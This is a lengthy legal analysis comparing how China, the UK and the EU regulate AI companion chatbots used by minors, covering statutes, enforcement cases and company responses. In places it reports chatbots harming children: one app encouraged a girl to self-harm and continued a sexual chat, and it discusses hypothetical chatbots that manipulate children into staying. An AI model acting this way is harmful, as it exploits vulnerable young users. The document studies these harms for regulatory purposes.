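Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and make the provider stop registering new users. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can shut down the service and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Even the maximum fine is tiny for a company like ByteDance, which owns Doubao, so a shutdown is the greater threat.

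### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC published the draft of the 2026 Measures, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）*, on 27 December 2025. The final version is stricter in some places and looser in others.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with tools and education excluded |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship at any age under 18 | No virtual intimate relationships under 18; consent for other companion services under 14 |
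| Suicidal users | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Emergency contacts | Required from minors and older people | Required from users generally |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
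| After two hours | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Fines | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The final text forbids virtual boyfriends for 16-year-olds, which the draft allowed with a parent's consent. But it no longer requires that consent for a companion that acts only as a friend. The lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2025) had noted in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the draft's consent rule went beyond data protection law, which requires a guardian's consent only under 14. The final text also requires consent only under that age.

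Human takeover would have needed trained staff at all hours. Singer and Sheehan report the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that it could also have made a crisis worse. A user who believes the conversation is private may be alarmed when a stranger joins it. Dropping the requirement avoids this problem, but a suicidal child may then hear only from software until a relative responds.

Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC to soften the rule on training data, because Chinese companies rely heavily on conversations to improve their models. The final rule is still a substantial change for companion services. 段 and colleagues expect that companies will have to change their practice if they now train on chats unless users opt out.

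### The voluntary standard for minors

In October 2025, the Cyber Security Association of China published a separate voluntary standard, *向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), numbered T/CSAC 023-2025. It applies to generative AI in general, including homework helpers and general-purpose chatbots. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the companion app maker MiniMax helped draft it, alongside state research institutes and a court. Liu Xiaochun, the critic of minors' mode, is also listed as a drafter.

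The standard lists several ways to identify minors: a phone or identity card number, the national identity system for games, a question about age, and software that infers age. It does not rank them, so a company can follow the standard by only asking for a birth date.

The standard recommends adapting content, functions and hours to the child's age, with the same default time limits as minors' mode on phones. Its most specific recommendation is that smart devices with voice functions made for children under eight should not use generative AI at all. This conflicts with the spirit of the 2026 Measures, which encourage companion services in childcare. A talking toy using generative AI for a six-year-old would be lawful if a parent consented and the toy did not pose as a relative, but it would go against the standard.

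Companies should also assess the risks of letting minors create their own characters or use AI companions, and restrict these functions where appropriate. The standard does not specify the restrictions.

Its section on training data is more detailed. A company that trains on personal information that a minor typed in needs the minor's consent, or a guardian's if the child is under 14. It should not collect data that a child or guardian has refused to share. Illegal and harmful material should make up no more than 5% of the raw dataset, and the company should filter it out before training. At least one reviewer should approve each safety label that staff attach to the data. For educational models, companies should also remove factual errors from the data.

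### School guidance

In 2025, China's education ministry issued guidance for schools that bars primary pupils from using open-ended generative AI on their own but lets teachers use it with them in class. Lower secondary pupils may explore the logic of generated answers, and upper secondary pupils may use AI for investigative projects. Under the guidance, pupils should not hand in AI answers as their own work.

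The guidance applies to schools, so it does not require Doubao to refuse a nine-year-old's homework question at home. Schools can, however, teach children how companion chatbots work. 钟 reports a suggestion that pupils build a simple chatbot and change its personality, instructions and way of answering. A child who has instructed a chatbot to "always agree with me" may feel less flattered when it agrees.

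### Whether a general-purpose chatbot is covered

Suppose a 15-year-old uses Doubao for algebra, but on most nights also tells it how lonely she is at school. Article 2 excludes educational services only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so the algebra alone does not exempt Doubao. But Article 2 does not make clear whether a company "provides" emotional interaction when it offers a general tool that a user chooses to confide in.

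The 2026 Measures probably don't cover Doubao's ordinary chat if coverage depends on how a product is designed. If it depends on how people actually use the product, Doubao's operator has to find the users who confide in the chatbot and apply the companion rules to them.

Zhang's interpretation combines the two. Tools for looking things up or writing documents fall outside the rules, but a tool that quietly acquires an "emotional memory" and gradually becomes a companion breaks them. On this view, the girl's case depends heavily on whether Doubao remembers from one night to the next that she is lonely and builds on it.

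Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, proposed a more mechanical test for the draft Measures. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, a conversation counts as emotional interaction if it meets two of three conditions: the system recognises emotions, the result affects its answers, and it replies in a structured, empathetic style. A chatbot that detects a user's sadness and softens its reply meets two, so the test would cover most modern chatbots, at least for part of a conversation. It does not require the interaction to be "continuing", a condition that the CAC added later.

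A technical standard could settle the question. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards had called for proposals by February 2026. When the Measures took effect in July, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said supporting standards were still needed (郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*).

In *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement* (2026), the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin find the term "emotional interaction" in the definitions too abstract and fear that regulators will apply strict rules to harmless tools. The exclusions in Article 2 answer part of this objection, but they do not resolve it for products that are both tools and companions.

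Dong and Wang would limit the rules to services whose main function or feature is to build, maintain or strengthen a continuing emotional relationship. They would name typical cases, such as AI pets, virtual companions and simulated relatives, and list more exclusions. Companies could then tell more easily whether the rules apply to them. But the rules would probably no longer cover Doubao's ordinary chat, however much the girl relied on it.

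Dong and Wang also criticize the final text for dropping the draft's definition of a provider, leaving it unclear what duties a company has if it only supplies the underlying model to an app. They further object that the Measures identify vulnerable people by age alone, although a 19-year-old with a serious mental illness may need more protection than a healthy 17-year-old. They propose assessing users' mental state before letting them use highly immersive features. That could identify some people at risk, but companies would have to collect even more intimate information, including from children.

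The regulator's published reasons concern the Measures as a whole. *告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026) reports that a CAC official cited the services' promise in culture, childcare and care for older people, and risks including harm to minors and threats to users' lives. Lawyers and analysts offer reasons for the narrow scope. 段 and colleagues write that it spares the rest of the industry and concentrates supervision where emotional manipulation is most likely. Singer and Sheehan thought the CAC was unlikely to apply the draft's strict rules to every chatbot, because the limits on training data would have hurt China's competitiveness.

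These reasons are sensible for exempting a spreadsheet assistant but weaker for a chatbot that children confide in. On the design-based reading, Article 13 would not require the provider to contact anyone if the 15-year-old became suicidal. Article 14 would not stop Doubao from playing her boyfriend either, although the general content rules would still apply. The draft State Council rules of September 2026 would narrow this gap for under-16s if regulators applied them to general-purpose chatbots.

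### Enforcement against companion apps

In June 2025, before the 2026 Measures, the Shanghai internet regulator summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, a companion app, over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors. Chinese media had reported that an AI chat app continued a sexual conversation after a girl said she was 10, and encouraged her to cut her wrists. Dong and Wang link that case to Zhumengdao.

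Developers can also face criminal charges, which carry much heavier penalties than the fines in Article 30. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind the companion app Alien Chat to prison for producing obscene material for profit. They appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026. The charge concerned sexual content, so the case offers little evidence of how courts would treat emotional dependence.

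冯's newspaper group tested several companion apps in April and May 2026 and found that users could skip the youth mode with one tap. When lower secondary school came up in a chat, one character said it was never too early to start dating. After the report, a district regulator in Hangzhou had EchoMe removed from app stores, and it had not returned by 21 July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service. When the reporters checked MoMood again in July, users under 18 had to give a guardian's details and could choose only English practice or characters that teach how to manage emotions.

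The largest companies removed features before anyone had ruled on whether the new Measures covered them. Tencent closed the custom characters in its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba announced they would do the same in Doubao and Qianwen on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. The companies kept their ordinary chatbots open, which suggests they think the Measures do not cover ordinary chat.

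Zhang told 冯 that users had created too many characters for the companies to check each one, so closing the whole feature was safer. Xue similarly attributes the closures to the cost of compliance and the vague definition. The closures also removed characters that adults could lawfully have kept. Some users moved to other companion apps, which began asking for identity documents, according to Sixth Tone. Doubao let its users transfer their data to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app.

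Some of these apps now check age more strictly. 钟 found that EVE and MoMood ask users whether they are 18, and those who say yes must enter their name, identity card number and an emergency contact. A child can no longer get in just by ticking a box, but can still use an adult's details. Some platforms also lock minors out from 10 pm to 6 am.

After 15 July, 冯's colleagues found that the app Miaowu Xiaoshouji had introduced identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. On 20 July the CAC announced a national campaign whose targets included AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. In Shanghai alone, regulators had already taken down 14,000 characters, according to the technology analyst Tian Feng. Regulators can find such characters by searching an app's public catalogue, but they cannot tell from the catalogue whether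 a friendly character has made a child dependent on it.

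## The UK Children's Code and Online Safety Act

Britain protects minors who use chatbots mainly through two sets of rules written with other services in mind. The Children's Code covers what online services do with children's personal data, while the Online Safety Act 2023 covers illegal and harmful content. Neither contains anything like China's ban on virtual partners, and the Act does not cover some chatbots. In 2026 ministers took powers to fill the gaps, but by 8 December they had not used those powers to make any chatbot rules.

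### What the Children's Code is and whom it covers

Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner, who heads the data protection regulator (the ICO), to write a code on designing services for children, according to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020). The Code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt.

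The ICO's *Age appropriate design code* explains how the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) applies to children and, according to its foreword, is not a new law. A company that ignores one of its standards does not automatically break the law, but the ICO and the courts must take the Code into account when they decide whether the company has broken the UK GDPR. Fines under the UK GDPR can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

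The Code applies to online services "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. It covers a service even if children are not its intended users, according to the ICO's *Introduction to the Age appropriate design code*. Access is "likely" if it is more probable than not, and in later guidance the ICO looks for a significant number of child users, meaning more than a trivial number. Ofcom, the communications regulator that also enforces the Online Safety Act, reports in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that about eight in ten British children now use chatbots, so the large general-purpose ones easily meet this test.

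Writing "adults only" in its terms does not exempt a companion app from the Code, but an effective age check would. Online counselling services for children are exempt, but general wellbeing apps are not. The provider of a chatbot sold as a "therapist" could therefore argue that the chatbot is a counselling service, and the ICO would have to decide whether software can qualify as one.

The Code has 15 standards:

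| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Best interests | Make the child's best interests a primary consideration in design |
| 2. Impact assessment | Assess and reduce the risks to children from the use of their data |
| 3. Age-appropriate application | Establish age with a certainty that suits the risk, or protect every user as a child |
| 4. Transparency | Explain data use briefly, in language that suits the child's age |
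| 5. Detrimental use | Do not use data in ways shown to harm children's wellbeing |
| 6. Policies | Keep to the company's own published rules |
| 7. Default settings | Set privacy to high unless there is a compelling reason not to |
| 8. Data minimisation | Collect only what the part of the service in use needs |
| 9. Data sharing | Do not disclose children's data without a compelling reason |
| 10. Geolocation | Keep location tracking off by default |
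| 11. Parental controls | Show the child an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring |
| 12. Profiling | Keep it off by default unless there is a compelling reason |
| 13. Nudge techniques | Do not steer children into giving up data or privacy |
| 14. Connected toys | Apply the Code to toys and devices too |
| 15. Online tools | Give children easy ways to use their data rights and report concerns |

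### How the standards would change a chatbot

The best-interests standard comes from the UN Convention. A provider may still make money, but according to the Code's explanatory text, commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. For example, a company could not design a chatbot to remember everything a child says, rather than forget after each conversation, merely because memory brings users back.

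The company has to work through such choices in a data protection impact assessment, which sets out what data the service uses, why it needs them, the risks and how the company will reduce them. For a chatbot, the assessment has to account for children sharing sensitive information without being asked, such as a diagnosis or a family secret.

Under the Code's standard on age, companies can either find out how old users are, with more certainty where the risk is greater, or give everyone the protections meant for children. The Code also describes five stages of childhood (0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17), because a seven-year-old needs simpler explanations than a 16-year-old. Unlike China's age bands, these stages do not come with time limits.

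The Code's high-privacy defaults could change chatbots the most. Optional uses of data, including personalisation, must stay off until the child turns them on. On a homework chatbot, these probably include memory between conversations and the use of chats to train future models. The Code lets a company use the data that its core service needs, so a companion app's provider could argue that memory is not optional because the app offers a friend who remembers past conversations. The provider's description of its product therefore affects how much privacy a child gets.

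Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their data, for example by inferring their mood from their messages. A provider could probably show a compelling reason for a system that detects suicidal messages and leave it on for every child. It would struggle to justify a system that sends a child a notification when it infers that they are lonely.

The standard on nudges was written with buttons and menus in mind, such as a large bright "yes" beside a small grey "no". A chatbot can also nudge through what it says. If it tells a 12-year-old, "I'd understand you better if I knew which school you go to," it is encouraging her to hand over data the service does not need. The provider has to test conversations to find nudges like this, because reviewing the screen design will not reveal them.

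This standard covers only data and privacy, so it does not stop a chatbot from pressing a child to keep talking. The standard on detrimental use comes closer to doing so. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* discourages companies from using personal data to keep children engaged and suggests features such as a pause button. A chatbot that brings up a girl's quarrel with her friend when she tries to leave uses her data to keep her there. But a chatbot that says "Don't go yet" to everyone uses hardly any personal data, so the Code probably does not cover it. China's rule on leaving a conversation applies in both cases.

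The Code does not require providers to offer parental controls, whereas China's companion rules require an overview for guardians. But if a provider lets parents monitor a child's activity, the Code requires it to show the child an obvious sign while they are doing so. Like China's alerts to guardians, the sign may make a teenager confide less, but without it she might tell a chatbot about her violent father, unaware that he is monitoring the chat.

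The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a duty about children to Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which requires data protection by design and by default. Since 5 February 2026, online services that children are likely to use have had to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when choosing their technical and organisational measures, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a guide on the Northern Irish business site nibusinessinfo. These matters are how best to protect and support children who use the service, their lower awareness of risks and rights, and their different needs at different ages. The ICO can now rely directly on this legal duty, but providers only have to take these matters into account, and the Act does not say what they must build.

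### The investigation of Snap's My AI

The ICO's best-known chatbot case began before the 2025 Act. In 2023, Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app Snapchat. Snap released it to paying subscribers on 27 February and to all users on 19 April, according to the ICO's *Other decisions* (2024). Snapchat then had 21 million monthly users in the UK, including many aged 13 to 17.

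The ICO opened an investigation in June and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October for alleged breaches of Articles 35 and 36 of the UK GDPR. Article 35 requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before using data in a way likely to create a high risk. If the assessment finds a high risk that the company cannot reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the ICO before starting.

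The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of generative AI, particularly to children (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). A final notice could have barred Snap from offering My AI to UK users until it completed an adequate assessment.

Snap wrote four versions of the assessment during 2023, according to the law firm Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, but the part on risk was a cursory, high-level table. The Article 36 allegation depended on a statement in the early versions that My AI posed a high risk to children which Snap had not reduced. If that was true, Snap should have consulted the ICO. Snap told the ICO that the statement was a mistake and had never been its view, and the ICO accepted its evidence, according to Bird & Bird's *Snap My AI*.

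Snap had revised the assessment by 22 November 2023. In the new version, Snap examined how generative AI differed from its earlier technology and how generative AI affected the amount of sensitive data the company handled. Snap also assessed the risks to 13- to 17-year-olds in more detail and explained how far each safeguard would reduce them.

The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), dated 21 May, found that the revised assessment met Article 35 and that Snap had not infringed Article 36. Snap paid no fine and My AI stayed available. The ICO's statement that day, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), told the industry to address such risks before putting products on the market.

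The case shows that the ICO can make a large company explain and justify what it does with children's data. But My AI had been open to every Snapchat user for seven months before Snap had an assessment that satisfied the regulator. Bird & Bird describes improvements to that assessment. They may have led Snap to change how My AI treats a 14-year-old, but the decision did not require it to.

The decision also did not assess whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law, so it gives other companies no guidance on whether a chatbot's memory or friendly questions comply with the Code. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, noted that My AI remained under scrutiny on other parts of the UK GDPR. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at the firm, warned companies not to dismiss the case just because it ended without enforcement, since Snap had persuaded the regulator only by engaging with it in detail.

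### What the Code has changed, and its critics

The Code's effects are easier to see on social media than on chatbots. In the summer of 2021, just before companies had to comply, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for under-16s. YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening.

In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, found 128 changes to children's safety or privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 42 came in 2021, more than in any other year.

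The timing suggests that the Code had an effect, but the count gives a new help page the same weight as a change that makes millions of accounts private, and it cannot show whether children were better off. The four companies also faced pressure from American politicians in 2021 and were preparing for new European rules. Wood had worked for the regulator, and the research centre that published the study is a joint venture with 5Rights, a charity whose founder, Baroness Kidron, campaigned for the Code.

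Critics have long complained that the Code is vague. A company must judge what counts as a "compelling reason", or when a use of data harms a child's wellbeing, and it may not learn that it was wrong until the ICO investigates. The ICO replies that its approach is proportionate and risk-based, and it offers free tools, including a self-assessment on best interests. Companies can use these to organise their thinking, but not to determine whether a companion chatbot's memory is lawful. The complaint is fair for chatbots, because the ICO's one full decision dealt only with the impact assessment.

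Another criticism is that a privacy code pushes services to collect more data. To treat children differently, a company has to know which users are children, which may mean checking everyone's age. News publishers raised this during the consultation on the 2019 draft because they feared having to put age checks in front of their articles. The ICO addresses this in the standard on age, which lets a company skip age checks if it gives all its users the protections meant for children. Companies also may not use data collected for an age check for any other purpose.

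Turning off tracking for everyone works well for a news site, which loses little by it, but less well for a chatbot, because adults want memory and personalisation. A chatbot provider therefore has a strong commercial reason to identify the minors instead, and the cheapest way to do that is to analyse everyone's conversations.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Code regulates how a chatbot uses data, but it does not directly regulate the chatbot's answers. If a chatbot gives a 14-year-old instructions for starving herself, the Online Safety Act is the more relevant law, provided it covers the chatbot. As passed in 2023, the Act can apply to a chatbot in three ways.

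- **User-to-user services.** The Act covers services on which people can come across content that other users have posted or shared. In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom explained that this includes a site where users create chatbot characters for other people to talk to.
- **Search services.** It covers services that search more than one website or database, which includes a chatbot that looks things up on the live internet.
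- **Pornography.** A service that publishes pornographic images or video, including images made by AI, must use strong age checks. The Act's definition leaves out content that consists only of text, so a sexual conversation in writing does not count.

A private companion app can avoid all three. If it offers one character to one user, generates replies from the model alone and has no way of sharing them, it involves no content from other people and no search. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) concluded that such standalone chatbots were not in scope. The chatbots children are most likely to become attached to may therefore be subject to the fewest duties.

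Since July 2025, services covered by the Online Safety Act that children are likely to use have had to protect them from legal but harmful material as well as illegal content. They must assess the risks and prevent children from seeing material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The government believes that the Online Safety Act already covers most of the chatbots popular with children. That is plausible, since the widely used general-purpose chatbots can search the web. It is less clear whether the Act applies when such a chatbot answers from its training without searching. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026), by a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, calls chatbots a blind spot in the Act. It cites a *Financial Times* report that ministers wanted to bring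 ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok "clearly" within the Act, which suggests that their legal position was unclear.

### Grok and the powers taken in 2026

The gap became a political problem in early 2026, when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images appeared. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, because that service showed the images only to the person who had requested them.

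On 16 February the government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Lauro Fava of Pinsent Masons objected in *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* that chatbots would need their own rules, which would complicate an already too prescriptive law. Companies have made the opposite complaint about the Code, which they say gives too little detail.

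On 18 March the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulation by Ofcom. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services by regulations, without another full Act. It also creates narrower offences aimed at AI tools for making intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

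A second law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or to particular features. Both became law at the end of April, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Children's Code | In force since September 2020 |
| Duty to consider children's higher protection matters | In force since 5 February 2026 |
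| Online Safety Act duties for chatbots that search or let users share content | In force |
| Illegal content duties for other chatbots | Consultation open until 26 January 2027; regulations planned for 2027 |
| No sexual chatbots or sexual features for under-18s | Announced June 2026; not in force |
| Compulsory breaks for under-18s | Announced July 2026; not in force |
| Minimum age for general-purpose chatbots | The government decided against one in June 2026 |
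| Minimum age of 16 for social media accounts | Regulations before Parliament; planned start 26 May 2027 |

The consultation on the remaining chatbots opened on 8 December. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the government is asking how, not whether, to close the gap, and proposes a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and AI agents that act for a user, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026).

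The plan covers illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide. Material that promotes eating disorders is often legal, and the Act restricts it only through its separate duties to protect children. Unless ministers also extend those duties, a private companion chatbot would have to avoid encouraging a girl to kill herself but could still teach her to hide from her parents that she has stopped eating. The Act would bar a chatbot that searches the web from doing either.

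### Sexual chatbots, breaks and minimum ages

The second set of plans came out of a public consultation that ran from March to May 2026. The government asked whether chatbots should have a minimum age, according to the law firm CMS (2026). It also asked about raising the age of digital consent, which is now 13 (Inside Privacy, *UK Government launches consultation on children's online experiences*, 2026). From that age, children can agree to the use of their data without a parent.

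More than 90% of the parents who responded to the government's consultation supported a minimum age for chatbots, as did 66% of the children. People who respond to consultations tend to have strong views, so these shares are probably higher than in the whole population. Ministers still decided against a general age limit. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the June progress statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites chatbots' help with learning, particularly for children with special educational needs.

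The UK government chose an age limit of 18 for sexual use of chatbots. Under-18s will not be able to use chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships. General-purpose chatbots will stay open to them, but users will have to prove they are over 18 to use features that allow sexually explicit conversation. This would also cover sexual text, which the Online Safety Act's rules on pornography leave out.

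In *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*, the minister then responsible told Parliament that Britain was becoming the first country to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s. China had issued its ban on virtual partners for minors two months earlier, and that ban took effect in July. The British rule still awaits regulations.

The Chinese ban is also broader in one respect, because the British statement refers to "sexual relationships" and "sexual role-playing", so a virtual boyfriend that never mentions sex may remain lawful for a 14-year-old. Kendall spoke more broadly of sexual or romantic role-play, according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). The government will have to settle in the regulations whether it meant to include romantic role-play that isn't sexual. Parents who answered the consultation ranked simulated romance among the riskiest things a chatbot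 can do.

In July the department published its full response, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026). It promises compulsory breaks for all under-18s who use chatbots, to reduce long sessions and emotional attachment. An expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner will advise on the frequency and length of the breaks. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt.

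Some evidence from the consultation supports the idea. Of the 16- to 21-year-olds who replied, 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations, and 68% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. A break addresses the first concern more directly than the second, since a child can return to the same virtual friend afterwards.

The plan also creates an age-assurance problem, because providers must give breaks to minors but not necessarily to adults, and the government will not require an age check to use a general-purpose chatbot. Providers will have to estimate ages from behaviour, trust a typed birth date or interrupt everyone, including adults in the middle of long tasks.

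Ministers have been more cautious on mental health. They have promised action against chatbots that give children harmful advice, and may ban minors from some services if other measures fail. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, can already act against products that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. General-purpose chatbots make no such claim, yet 18% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who replied to the children's consultation indicated that young people see chatbots as a source of emotional or mental health support. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper published in November, considers what AI companions could mean for online safety.

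The planned age limit for social media will affect chatbots only indirectly. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), it applies to platforms that show people other users' content and have an infinite feed or certain other features that keep people engaged. It doesn't cover a one-to-one chatbot, which has no other users. But the government expects the limit to cover Snapchat and X, so a 15-year-old would lose the chatbot inside Snapchat along with her account, and could replace it with a separate companion app. A companion app with an endless public feed of other people's characters might also count as social media. Both Houses of Parliament still have to approve the regulations, and Ofcom is due by 7 May to name the large services they cover, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026).

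### Early evidence on the Online Safety Act

The existing duties have had disappointing early results. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair, Baroness Keeley, cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them took effect. The finding concerns online services in general, and nine months is a short time for companies to rebuild their systems. The Act will not be fully in force until mid-2027, according to Woodhouse's House of Commons Library briefing, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), so its effects may also take longer to appear.

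Children also get round the checks, and 32% admitted doing so in research by the charity Internet Matters, which the July response cites. The most common method was giving a false birth date, used by 13% of 9- to 16-year-olds, followed by using someone else's account, at 9%.

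## EU rules on platforms, AI systems and children's data

The European Union has no law in force that deals specifically with minors and chatbots. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists three general laws that may apply to companion chatbots: the Digital Services Act (DSA), the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

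Suppose a 14-year-old girl in France talks every evening to a companion app. Its only character acts as her friend, remembers what she tells it and sells virtual clothes that she can dress it in. Nobody else can see the chats. The DSA probably doesn't cover this app. The AI Act limits how the app may influence her, and the GDPR limits what the company may do with her messages. In autumn 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two more laws that would cover the app much more fully, but neither is in force.

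### The Digital Services Act and private chatbots

Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. It has applied since 2024 and exempts micro and small enterprises (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). It also bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors, but does not require them to collect extra data to determine whether a user is a minor.

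In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on Article 28. It recommends that platforms make minors' accounts private by default, adjust their recommender systems so that minors see harmful content less often, and switch off features that encourage excessive use.

The guidelines also cover chatbots built into platforms. A platform should assess the risks to minors before offering a chatbot, and should not switch it on automatically or push minors to use it. Minors should be able to turn it off easily. The platform should warn them that talking to a chatbot differs from talking to a person and that its answers may be wrong. It should not use the chatbot to nudge them into spending money. This advice mostly concerns how children come across chatbots and what warnings they see, and includes nothing like China's ban on virtual partners. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission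 uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28.

The girl's app falls outside these rules because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, and her messages go only to the company. If the app let users publish their own characters for others to talk to, it would probably count as a platform, at least for that feature.

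Article 28 therefore covers a chatbot inside Snapchat but not a private companion app. In a June survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, 23% of the 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI built into social media and 16% used AI companions (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*).

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, the largest general-purpose chatbot, a very large online search engine, which places it under the DSA's strictest rules. This category covers search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the DSA defines a search engine as a service for searching "in principle, all websites", which ChatGPT has been able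 to do since it gained access to the web.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce its service's risks, including those to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Article 28 does not apply to search engines, so OpenAI has to consider minors as part of this wider risk assessment.

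Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. If a girl asks ChatGPT to find websites about extreme diets, the DSA clearly applies. If she tells it that she is lonely and it replies without searching, it is much less clear whether the DSA applies, and the same is true of Britain's Online Safety Act. The Commission could argue that OpenAI cannot assess the effects on her mental health from searches alone, since she has both kinds of exchange in the same conversation.

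The campaign group CCDH (2026) has asked the EU to add "online chatbots" to the DSA as a separate category when it reviews the law in 2027. It also asked the Commission to designate large stand-alone chatbots as search engines, as the Commission has now done with ChatGPT. Designation cannot help with the girl's app, which does not search the web and probably has far fewer than the 45 million users required. A new category without a user threshold could cover it.

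The Commission has enforced the DSA's rules on minors mainly against social media and pornography sites. Galissaire lists preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design and against Meta over children under 13 using Instagram and Facebook. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### The AI Act's ban on exploiting a child's age

The AI Act applies to the girl's app whether or not anyone else can see her chats. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. To show that the app breaks this rule, a regulator would have to prove three things:

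1. The app exploits a vulnerability that the girl has because of her age.
2. It aims to distort her behaviour materially, or has that effect.
3. This causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

If the character begged her to stay whenever she tried to leave, and she talked to it until two in the morning, a regulator could argue that the pleas changed what she did and that a 14-year-old finds such pleas harder to resist than an adult does. One late night is hardly significant harm, but the case would be much stronger if she stopped sleeping properly, missed school for weeks or hurt herself.

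Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that help courts interpret it, harm can build up over time without any single message being harmful, and the company does not need to have intended it. This would help the regulator, but it would still have to link the harm to the app, and research cannot yet show whether chatbot use causes loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use. The best evidence about one girl would probably be the company's own records of how long she spent on the app and what the character told her.

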